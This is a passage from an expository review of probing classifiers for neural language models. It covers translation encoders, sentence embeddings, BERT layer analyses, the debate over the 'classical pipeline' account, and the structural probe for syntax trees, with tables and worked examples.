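| Czech, characters | 78.3 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

Context helps, since layer 1 always beats layer 0. Layer 1 also usually beats layer 2, and the same was true of Arabic. Yet the second layer improved the translations, raising the BLEU score of the Arabic–Hebrew system by 1.11 with word input and 0.56 with character input. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers deal with the structure of words and higher layers with their meaning. They didn't probe for meaning, so the part about higher layers was a guess at the time. The differences between layers 1 and 2 are also small, and although the appendix states that layer 1 was best throughout, its figures for Czech with character input are higher for layer 2.

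In the paper's comparison of target languages, Arabic vectors from the system that translated into English scored highest on the probe, followed by those from the German system and then the Hebrew one. The opposite might be expected, because Hebrew has word forms similar to Arabic's and English has few, so translating into Hebrew could teach a system more about Arabic word forms. Translation quality was also best into English, so it was possible that any system that did its own task well would have good vectors.

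To test this, Belinkov and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a system with the same design that only has to reproduce its input, here Arabic from Arabic. It reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, and its BLEU score was very high. Its vectors were nevertheless worse for predicting Arabic tags than those of the translation systems. German and Czech gave the same result:

| Source language | Into English | Into Arabic | Into itself |
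|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93.5 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| Czech | 75.7 | 75.2 | 71.8 |

Belinkov and colleagues concluded that a better system learns more informative vectors only if it is translating and not just memorising. This seems plausible, because a system that copies "empfängt" to "empfängt" needs to know which word it is but has little reason to represent it as a verb. The finding may not hold in general. Belinkov and colleagues repeated it in their 2019 article, but added that Bisazza and Tump had found contrasting results in a similar experiment with finer-grained tags.

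Another experiment in the 2017 paper shows even more clearly that probing accuracy can stay high when translation quality is poor. When Belinkov and colleagues removed the attention mechanism from an English–Arabic system, its BLEU score fell from 13.37 to 5.04, so it could barely translate. The probe's accuracy on the decoder's vectors fell only from 86.71% to 85.54%. During this test the decoder received the correct Arabic words one at a time, so its vectors could reflect each word's class even if the system could not have produced that word itself.

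The 2019 article used a linear probe and added better reference points for judging its accuracy. For full morphological tags in German, assigning each word its most frequent tag was correct 68.3% of the time. Linear probes reached 80.5% on vectors from the translation encoder and 89.6% on vectors from a network that Belinkov and colleagues had trained to produce the tags. The translation encoder had therefore learned a good deal about German word forms, though less than the network trained directly on the tags.

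Some properties do not belong to exactly one vector, so Belinkov and colleagues also had to choose what to give the probe. To predict the syntactic relation between "Obama" and "receives", they joined the two words' vectors end to end. The probe only had to name the relation, because they had already specified which two words were linked and which depended on which. A character-based system has one vector per letter and none for the word. Using the vector at the last letter gave 88.3% on Czech morphology, while averaging over all the letters gave 84.9%, a larger gap than most of those between layers.

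### Probing the vector of a whole sentence

Some systems compress a sentence of any length into one vector of fixed size. In the mid-2010s researchers hoped to train these vectors once and use them for many tasks. They usually compared the vectors by scores on those tasks, but the scores only showed which vectors worked better, not what information they contained. Probes offered a more specific test. In 2016 Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik used simple classification tasks to look for evidence that a sentence vector reflects how the words' meanings combine.

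In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether a vector reflects three basic properties of a sentence: its length, the words it contains, and their order. They compared an LSTM autoencoder with a much cruder method, averaging the word2vec vectors of all the words. To test the encoders at their best, they trained the probes on 150,000 Wikipedia sentences that the encoders had already seen in training.

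For sentence length, the probe had to choose between eight ranges, and always choosing the most common one gave 20.1% accuracy. The probe scored between 82% and 87% on LSTM vectors with enough dimensions. It scored between 45% and 65% on averaged vectors, which surprised Adi and colleagues because averaging divides by the number of words and seems to remove the length. They first checked whether the probe was relying on words that tend to occur in long sentences. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the score only slightly, so that was not the main reason.

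Sentence length can be predicted from an average of word vectors because the size of the average depends on the number of words. The numbers in word vectors are spread around zero, so the positive and negative values largely cancel out in an average over many words. If the words behaved like independent random vectors of typical size $r$, the average of $n$ of them would have a typical size of about $r/\sqrt{n}$. The vector of a 20-word sentence would then be half as large as that of a 5-word sentence. Adi and colleagues found that the vectors did shrink as sentences got longer, with most of the change among short sentences, which fits the formula. Nobody designed the averaged vectors to encode length, and there is no reason to think a later system would use that information.

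To test for word content, Adi and colleagues gave the probe a sentence vector and a word's vector and asked whether the word was in the sentence. Half the examples had the answer yes. At first they drew the words for the "no" examples from the whole corpus, and the probe learned which words usually had the answer yes or no without comparing them with the sentence. They then used only words that were in "yes" examples for other sentences. On this version, averaged word vectors with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin. The LSTM's score peaked at 750 dimensions and then fell, even though the autoencoder as a whole kept getting better at reproducing sentences. Adi and colleagues suspected that the larger decoder predicted words well enough to rely less on the sentence vector.

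For word order, the probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. It was 91% accurate with 1,000-dimensional LSTM vectors and 70% accurate with averaged vectors, even though averaging discards word order completely. Adi and colleagues pointed out that some words tend to come before others. A probe that receives "the" and "capital" can make a good guess without the sentence vector, so the LSTM's result is better judged against 70% than against the 50% expected by chance.

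Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, designed ten tasks to avoid such problems. In each task, the probe receives only the sentence vector. Each has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all 5 to 28 words long and taken from a collection of books. They applied the tasks to three types of encoder, which they had trained in several ways, including translation, reproducing the input, writing out a parse tree, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All the encoders started from the same word vectors, so that differences between them would come from the design or the training.

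The table shows three reference scores as percentages. The first comes from always choosing the most common answer, and the second from a simple classifier whose only input is which words occur in the sentence. The third is an estimate of the best score one could reasonably expect.

| What the probe has to predict | Classes | Most common answer | Words only | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 6 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 100 |
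| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 1,000 | 0.5 | 97.8 | 100 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 8 | 17.9 | 24.1 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 20 | 5.0 | 41.9 | 84.0 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 2 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 2 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 85.0 |
| Number of the subject | 2 | 50.0 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Number of the object | 2 | 50.0 | 64.0 | 86.5 |
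| Whether a noun or verb is out of place | 2 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 81.2 |
| Whether two clauses are in the wrong order | 2 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 85.0 |

Long sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues chose sentences to remove the correlation between length and depth. One of their examples has 22 words and punctuation marks but a tree only five levels deep. For the out-of-place word, they picked a replacement that forms about equally common pairs with its neighbours, so that a probe could not detect the change from an unusual pair of words. For example, "spoonful" replaced "ploy" in "if it was real or a ploy". The ceilings are below 100% for two reasons. For tree depth, phrases, tense and number, an automatic parser produced the labels, and one of the researchers checked 200 sentences per task to estimate its accuracy. For the tasks with altered sentences, some alterations happened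 to make sense, so people could not always detect them.

The tense task shows how hard it is to isolate a property. No main verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe cannot memorise that "lied" is past. But most sentences contain other verbs, usually in the same tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence. The corresponding figures are 75.9% for the number of the subject and 78.7% for the number of the object. Averaged word vectors, which don't record which verb is the main one, did very well on all three tasks. A high score on tense is therefore weak evidence that an encoder identifies the main verb.

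The averaged vectors did no better than chance at detecting swapped words, an out-of-place word or reordered clauses, so these tasks give clearer evidence of what an encoder adds to its word vectors. However, the averaged vectors did unexpectedly well on top-level phrases and were well above chance on tree depth, far better than the classifier that used only the words. Conneau and colleagues suspected that these vectors carried more abstract features of the words.

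### Probes at each time step

All these studies look for a property in a finished representation. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) instead studied how a network arrives at its answer. They trained networks to work out nested arithmetic expressions, a task in which the correct intermediate results are known for any proposed procedure. Pictures of the vectors were enough to explain the solution for recursive networks, which combine the parts of an expression in the order the brackets dictate, but not for recurrent networks.

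An invented example, 5 − (2 + 1), shows how probes can help. One way to solve it is to work from left to right, keeping a running total and remembering that the minus sign before the bracket reverses the signs inside it. Another is to set the 5 aside, work out the bracket, and then subtract. Both methods give 2, but they produce different intermediate values.

| Symbol just read | Running total | Bracket first |
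|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| − | 5 | 5 |
| ( | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| + | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ) | 2 | 2 |

If the network keeps a running total, a probe should be able to recover 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2 from its hidden states. If it works out the bracket first, the other column should be easier to recover. Hupkes and colleagues used each hypothesis to predict what the hidden state would encode at every time step, and trained a probe, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to test each prediction. They concluded that the recurrent networks kept something like a running total, and argued that the technique, unlike most visualisation, would also work for larger networks that process real language.

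This test is stricter than a single score for tense or part of speech, because it compares competing hypotheses and each has to fit at every step. Hupkes and colleagues reasoned, in a passage that Belinkov quotes, that if a model computes or keeps track of some information, one should be able to extract it from the model's internal states. If so, a failure to extract the running total counts against the running-total hypothesis, but success doesn't prove it, because the network may not use the value that the probe recovers.

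### What researchers concluded from a score

Belinkov collected the varied phrases that probing papers used to state their conclusions. In a 2017 paper, he and his colleagues used the probe's accuracy as a proxy for the "quality" of the representation. Conneau and colleagues took a successful tense probe to mean that the encoder stores "readable" tense information, and Ettinger and colleagues wrote of "extractability". "Readable" and "extractable" describe how easily some classifier can get at the information, which raises the question of which classifier and how much training data. Quality is a judgement about the vector, and it depends on what the vector is for. The Arabic autoencoder's vectors, for example, were excellent for reproducing Arabic but poor for part-of-speech tagging.

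The comparisons in these papers are usually more convincing than the labels given to the results. When the same probe, trained on the same tagged words, scores 93.5% on German vectors from one encoder and 89.3% on those from another, the difference needs an explanation. A single score of 93.5% is much harder to interpret. Belinkov similarly wrote in 2021 that absolute claims about quality seem difficult to make, but that better controls had made relative claims about how extractable a property is possible. Those controls test, among other things, whether a high score reflects what the probe itself learned rather than information in the vectors.

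Low scores were equally open to interpretation. Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the hidden state does not represent the information. Adi and colleagues wrote that a property is not encoded if no classifier can learn to predict it, then corrected this in brackets to say that it is not encoded in a useful way, given how people are likely to use the vector. The correction matters because information can be present in a form that a given probe cannot decode. For example, if a label depends only on whether two neurons' activations have the same sign, no linear probe can classify all four combinations of signs correctly, but a probe with one hidden layer can. Conneau and colleagues therefore made their training sets large enough for researchers to train probes with several layers, in case a property was not linearly encoded.

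## Which layers of a model encode which properties

The translation encoders of 2017 had two LSTM layers for researchers to compare. BERT-large, the larger version of BERT, has 24 transformer layers above its input vectors, and in 2018 and 2019 several groups asked whether different layers hold different kinds of linguistic information. One answer that became widely known is that BERT handles parts of speech in its lower layers, then syntax, then meaning. The first and last steps of that order have some support, but the middle is much less certain.

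### Edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which uses one probe design for all properties so that they can be compared fairly. It treats every linguistic annotation as a set of edges, each with a label and one or two spans of neighbouring words. In "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", the edge for the semantic role of place has "receives" as its first span, "in the capital of USA" as its second, and "location" as its label. A part-of-speech edge has only one span, which is a single word.

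The probe works in four steps:

1. Run the sentence through the frozen model and keep one vector $e_i$ for each word.
2. Pass each vector in a span through a learned linear map to get $\tilde{e}_i$, give it a learned score $u_i$, and combine the span into one vector:

$$r = \sum_{i \in s} a_i \tilde{e}_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_{j \in s} \exp(u_j)}.$$

3. If there are two spans, join their vectors end to end.
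4. Feed the result to a small two-layer network, which gives a separate probability for each possible label.

The probe's input excludes the words outside the spans and the order in which the spans appeared in the sentence. Given only static vectors for "Obama" and "receives", the probe could not distinguish "Obama receives Netanyahu" from "Netanyahu receives Obama". If it correctly labels Obama as the one who acts, the contextual vectors must carry that information. However, the probe is given the correct spans, so its scores are not comparable with those of a parser that has to find them.

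Tenney and colleagues applied the probe to eight kinds of task. In most, it predicts properties already described, such as parts of speech, dependencies and semantic roles. In constituent labelling, it predicts the type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase. In proto-role labelling, it predicts finer properties of a participant, such as whether the participant was aware of the event. In relation classification, it predicts how two things are connected, such as cause and effect. For coreference, they added a second, harder test in the style of the Winograd schemas, in which resolving a pronoun usually takes some understanding of the situation.

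The table compares each model's contextual vectors with its static input vectors. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

| Property | ELMo, static | ELMo, contextual | BERT-large, static | BERT-large, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
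| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity types | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference, Winograd style | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

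Relations gained most from context, 22 points with ELMo. Most of this gain is possible without contextual vectors, because a single word elsewhere in the sentence, such as "caused", often gives the answer away. When Tenney and colleagues gave the static probe a plain list of the sentence's words, it closed more than 70% of the gap. The next largest gains were on semantic roles, constituents and dependencies. Core semantic roles, which depend closely on syntax, gained 19 points, while roles such as purpose and cause gained 9. Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors encode syntax more than higher-level meaning.

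That conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT-large, whose results were added in a revision. BERT-large gained 15.7 points on ordinary coreference, slightly more than the 15.2 it gained on dependencies. It even improved on the Winograd-style test, though with a wide margin of error.

Much of what ELMo adds also comes from nearby words. A static probe given one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap to full ELMo, and one given two on each side closed 79%. On constituents, two neighbours on each side were enough to match ELMo. But these local probes got much worse when the two words of a dependency were far apart. ELMo's score was only 7 points lower for words eight positions further apart than adjacent words, so it does carry some information over long distances.

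Tenney and colleagues found that a learned mixture of all of BERT's layers beat the top layer concatenated with the input vectors by 1 to 3 points on average. They took this as a sign that the most relevant information was in the intermediate layers.

### Mixing weights and added layers

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, turned this mixture into a way of locating properties. For a property $\tau$, the probe receives

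$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)},$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of word $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\gamma_\tau$ is an overall scale, and the mixing weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns the weights during training along with its other parameters. A large weight on layer 14 suggests that layer 14 is especially useful for the property. The centre of gravity summarises the weights as an average layer:

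$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\tau^{(\ell)}.$$

Their other measure uses a series of probes. The first sees only the input vectors, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on until the last sees every layer. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}),$$

where $P_\tau^{(\ell)}$ is the probe that sees layers 0 to $\ell$. Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by these gains, gives the expected layer:

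$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}.$$

This is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, leaving out those it gets right from the input vectors and those it never gets right. Here is an invented model with four layers above the input:

| Layer | Mixing weight | F1 with all layers so far | Gain |
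|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 70 | – |
| 1 | 0.10 | 84 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 88 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 90 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 90 | 0 |

The centre of gravity is $0 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 0.10 + 2 \times 0.20 + 3 \times 0.40 + 4 \times 0.25 = 2.7$. The expected layer is $(1 \times 14 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 2 + 4 \times 0) / 20 = 1.4$. The two numbers differ because most examples are easy enough to get right at layer 1, but a probe that can use every layer relies most on layer 3.

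BERT-large showed the same gap on a larger scale. For many properties, the biggest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the early gains to shortcuts, saying that the probe can predict many labels from shallow statistics and needs the higher layers only for the hard cases.

### The order from part of speech to coreference

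Tenney, Das and Pavlick report the same order in BERT-large on both measures, from lower to higher layers: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. The paper's title, "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline", refers to older NLP software, which often had stages in this order, each working on the output of the one before. The 12-layer BERT-base had broadly the same order, with each property at about the same relative position in the network.

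Probes for syntactic properties had most of their mixing weight on a few layers. Probes for proto-roles and relations had nearly equal weights on every layer, and their scores kept improving almost to the top layer. Entity types were hard to assign to any one layer, because the probe got many of them right at layer 1 and the rest only gradually over the later layers.

The order is an average over thousands of examples, and single sentences can depart from it. On a conference poster, Tenney, Das and Pavlick trace two examples layer by layer in BERT-base. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", Toronto is a baseball team, but the probes for the lower layers label it as a place. Its semantic role, as the one affected by "smoked", becomes stable at layers 2 to 3, and its entity label changes from place to organisation between layers 3 and 7. The role comes first here and may have helped to correct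 the entity type. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is a broadcaster. The part of speech of "today" changes from common to proper noun at layers 3 to 5, the entity label changes from date to organisation at layers 4 to 5, and the role follows at layers 6 to 9, which is close to the average order.

These examples are suggestive, but Tenney, Das and Pavlick picked them from sentences they had filtered for ambiguity. A different probe also makes the prediction at each layer, so a changed label might reflect a difference between two probes as well as a change in BERT's vectors. The researchers call their work exploratory and warn that finding a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it.

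### Recurrent networks and transformers

The idea that models encode linguistic properties in a certain order across their layers came partly from *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). They trained ELMo-style models with LSTM, transformer and convolutional layers on the same news text, and found that the type of network had surprisingly little effect on what each layer encoded. Linear probes for part of speech did best at the first of four LSTM layers, the second of six transformer layers and the third of sixteen convolutional layers. In each model, the best layer for constituents was the same as the best layer for part of speech or higher, and the best layer for coreference was the same as the one for constituents or higher.

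The input vectors, below all of these layers, mostly encoded information about word forms. Peters and colleagues tested them with analogies like those used for word2vec. The transformer's input vectors solved 87.1% of the grammatical analogies, such as "bird" to "birds", but only 48.8% of those about meaning, such as "Athens" to "Greece". The four-layer LSTM's input vectors solved 74.2% and 11.5%, respectively. GloVe vectors, which have no layers above them to supply meaning, scored just under 80% on both.

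Peters and colleagues tested coreference without training a probe. In 904 sentences with a pronoun, they chose the earlier noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's, after subtracting the average vector of the surrounding phrase and ruling out nouns that differed from the pronoun in number. With vectors from the best layers, this method was right 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the first noun of the right number.

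Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes for seventeen tasks on every layer of six models. BERT-large's best layers averaged 85.1 over ten test sets, against 59.9 for GloVe and 83.4 for the best specialised systems that did not use pretrained contextual vectors. The linear probes failed on some finer points of grammar. A linear probe on the best ELMo layer scored 67.5 at predicting the type of phrase three levels above a word in the syntax tree. A probe with a hidden layer reached 78.8, and one with its own small LSTM, which could also read neighbouring vectors, reached 85.0. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors did not contain all the information this task needs.

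They also found that the best layer depended on the type of network. In ELMo, the first LSTM layer was the best for most tasks, and scores fell towards the top. A probe predicting the type of a syntactic dependency scored 82.1 on ELMo's input vectors, 96.1 on layer 1 and 94.7 on layer 2. In transformers, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle.

The published scores also allow a rough check of the pipeline in BERT-large. The fourth column of the table below lists the layers that score within one point of the best. Supertags describe the phrases a word needs around it, and semantic dependencies link words by meaning instead of grammatical form.

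| Property | Layer 0 | Best score (layer) | Layers within one point | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.8 | 96.7 (13 and 14) | 5–20 | 92.6 |
| Semantic tags | 82.3 | 93.8 (13) | 5–19 | 88.3 |
| Supertags | 71.1 | 94.3 (16) | 13–19 | 87.7 |
| Type of syntactic dependency | 83.6 | 96.2 (16) | 13–19 | 91.1 |
| Type of semantic dependency | 81.3 | 93.9 (15) | 14–18 | 86.0 |
| Named entities | 54.0 | 84.4 (17) | 13–20 | 74.8 |
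| Coreference | 73.8 | 81.1 (21) | 19–22 | 79.4 |

Part of speech becomes easy to extract in early layers and coreference in late ones, which matches the pipeline order. The tasks between them don't follow that order. Semantic dependencies peak one layer below syntactic ones, and semantic tags behave like parts of speech. Sixteen layers do almost equally well on part of speech, so it makes little sense to assign it to a single layer.

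Liu and colleagues suggested that the drop at the top occurs because vectors have a fixed size, so a layer that specialises in the model's own training task may have less room for other information. They tested this on the ELMo models by training a new word-prediction classifier on each layer. In the LSTM versions, word prediction was better on higher layers, where the linguistic probes did worse. In a transformer version, word prediction was best on the top layer but did not improve steadily across the layers below it. Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, found a steadier rise in a six-layer BERT that they had trained on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Average word-prediction accuracy rose at every layer, from 3.7% on the input vectors to 31% at the top.

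Liu and colleagues thought it likely that the higher layers encode some semantic information because it happens to help predict words. On this explanation, no part of the network is dedicated to meaning.

The best layer also depends on the training data. When Liu and colleagues trained the ELMo design on the small Penn Treebank, the input vectors had the highest average score, 66.5, compared with 65.9 for layer 1. When they trained it on a much larger news collection, layer 1 scored 79.1 and the input vectors 64.4.

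Peters and colleagues had found coreference information near the top of a four-layer LSTM. When Liu and colleagues probed the same design, coreference scores fell at every layer, from 73.6 on the input vectors to 68.4 at layer 4. The difference probably comes from the examples. Peters and colleagues used only pronouns, and a reader can tell almost nothing about who is meant from the word "he" alone. Liu and colleagues included other mentions, so two of them could share a name, and the input vectors preserve a word's identity best. If so, neither result shows which layer best encodes coreference in general.

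### Objections to the pipeline

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) helped spread the idea that BERT encodes surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They ran the ten sentence-level probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues on each layer of BERT-base. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the published scores and found that the three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, but so did four of the five semantic tasks. For tense, layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 points.

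Niu and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure the agreement between each task's best layer and its supposed level in the pipeline. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. It was 0.596 with all tasks included but fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, so most of the apparent order came from those two tasks.

They then tested the two measures of Tenney, Das and Pavlick. The expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order ($r = 0.933$), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly ($r = 0.319$), and that correlation could not be distinguished from chance. The test appears to have used all eight tasks, including proto-roles and relations, which may be somewhat unfair to the original claim. Those two tasks have nearly equal weights on all layers, and in BERT-large equal weights always give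 a centre of gravity of 12. Still, this is a real weakness of the measure, because a value of 12 can mean that the information is in the middle layers or that it is spread across all of them.

Niu and colleagues also questioned the expected layer as a measure. The gains peaked within the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. For tasks later in the pipeline, the main difference was that the gains were spread more evenly across layers, which raises the expected layer without showing that the task is handled in a higher layer. They argued that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers. They also thought the "classical pipeline" was a naive view of the history of NLP. Many early researchers had wanted to leave ambiguities open from one stage to the next, and strict stages became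 popular only around 1980.

The GridLoc probe learns separate weights for words and layers in each sentence. It was trained on the ten tasks with 20 random seeds each, with 30 rounds of training recorded. $\tau$ was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. The layer with the most weight varied a good deal between sentences. For detecting swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. BERT was identical in both runs, so the layer reported as best depends partly on the probe.

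The weights on words varied much less across layers. For tense, the probe relied on the verb or its ending at almost every layer. The exception was the depth of the syntax tree, for which the probe relied on prepositions in lower layers (layer 3.2 on average) and nouns in higher ones (layer 7.3 on average). Prepositions and nouns are both parts of speech, so information from a single level of the pipeline can be in different layers.

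Two studies from 2020 had already raised doubts about the pipeline account. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* compared multilingual and single-language versions of BERT, and its detailed analysis of part-of-speech tagging did not support a neatly ordered pipeline. *Amnesic Probing* removed a property from one layer and measured how much BERT's word predictions worsened. When no input words were hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, even though an ordinary probe could extract it from any layer with over 80% accuracy. Removing named-entity information did the most damage in the last layers, which is consistent with the pipeline account.

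The evidence supports a looser order than the well-known progression from word form to syntax to meaning. Properties that can nearly be determined from a word's form alone are easy to extract from the low layers onward, while links between distant words often become easy to extract only in higher layers. This difference may simply reflect how much context each property requires. There is much weaker evidence that models encode meaning in higher layers than syntax.

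### Layers in larger language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the general picture but have not settled the dispute. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of work on syntax, compares 56 probing studies that report which layers gave the strongest results. These were most often the middle layers, as Liu and colleagues had found for BERT. According to the review, studies draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently and somewhat subjectively, which makes the count less precise.

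*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that large language models process syntax before meaning. Its own geometric analysis, which uses only linear methods, partly confirms this by finding that syntactic and semantic information are partially separated. This finding is closer to the mixed results for BERT than to a strict sequence of stages.

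Even if we knew reliably which layers encode which properties, we might learn little about how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, probed 32 open-weight transformer models for syntax and then tested them on English grammar. The syntactic features they extracted did not predict which models would do well.

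## Reading syntax trees from distances and attention

An edge probe is given the linked words as input, so it cannot show whether the links can be recovered from a model's vectors. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether whole syntax trees can be recovered from the distances between word vectors. Other researchers tried to read trees from BERT without training a probe, using its attention weights or the effect of hiding words.

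### The structural probe

The distance between two words in a syntax tree is the number of edges on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four edges from it in the tree, while "chef" is one edge from it. Anyone who knows the tree distance between every pair of words can redraw the tree by joining the pairs at distance 1.

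Vectors contain much besides syntax, so there is no reason to expect the plain distance between them to match the tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a matrix $B$ that transforms every vector in the same way, and measured the squared distance between the results:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2.$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these numbers close to the tree distances $d_T$ in sentences that people have parsed. For a sentence of $n$ words, the loss is

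$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|.$$

Take the sentence "Obama often receives Netanyahu", in which the other three words all depend on "receives". Suppose a model gives the words these invented vectors:

- Obama: (1.0, 0.1, 0, 3)
- often: (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0)
- receives: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- Netanyahu: (0.2, 0, 1.1, 3)

The fourth number marks names and has nothing to do with the tree. Suppose training has produced a $B$ that keeps the first three numbers and drops the fourth.

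| Pair | Edges in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama – receives | 1 | 10.01 | 1.01 |
| often – receives | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| receives – Netanyahu | 1 | 10.25 | 1.25 |
| Obama – often | 2 | 10.53 | 1.53 |
| often – Netanyahu | 2 | 10.49 | 1.49 |
| Obama – Netanyahu | 2 | 1.86 | 1.86 |

The predicted parse is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. After the transformation, the three shortest links are the correct ones. Before it, the minimum spanning tree joins Obama to Netanyahu because both are names, so only two of the three links are right. The errors in the distances after $B$ still add up to 1.70. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the loss is $2 \times 1.70 / 16$, or about 0.21.

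Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, but did not establish why. Coenen and colleagues later offered a theoretical reason, which the four-word tree illustrates. With ordinary distances, "receives" would have to lie exactly halfway between "Obama" and "often", and also exactly halfway between "Obama" and "Netanyahu". "Often" and "Netanyahu" would then be the same point, although they should be 2 apart. With squared distances, each edge of the tree can be a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two words then equals the number of edges between them.

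Distances do not determine which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, which transforms each word's vector so that its squared length approximates the word's depth in the tree. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combined the two probes with another algorithm to produce directed trees. These trees do not include the type of each dependency. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) proposed a probe that represents the type by using the angle between words as well as their distance.

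### Scores and the rank of the matrix

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the percentage of correct links in the predicted trees. The distance correlation compares the ranking of predicted distances in a sentence with the true ranking. The last column gives the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe identified the root, the word at the top of the tree.

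| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, input vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of input vectors, nearby words counting most | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| ELMo input vectors passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
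| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The probe scored 26.8 on ELMo's input vectors, which shows that it cannot learn to parse from word identity alone. The untrained LSTM is a harder comparison because it can mix in context as well as ELMo's first layer can. Its trees differed from a chain of neighbouring words mostly in small ways. ELMo still scored 17 points higher than the untrained LSTM, and that gain must come from training on text.

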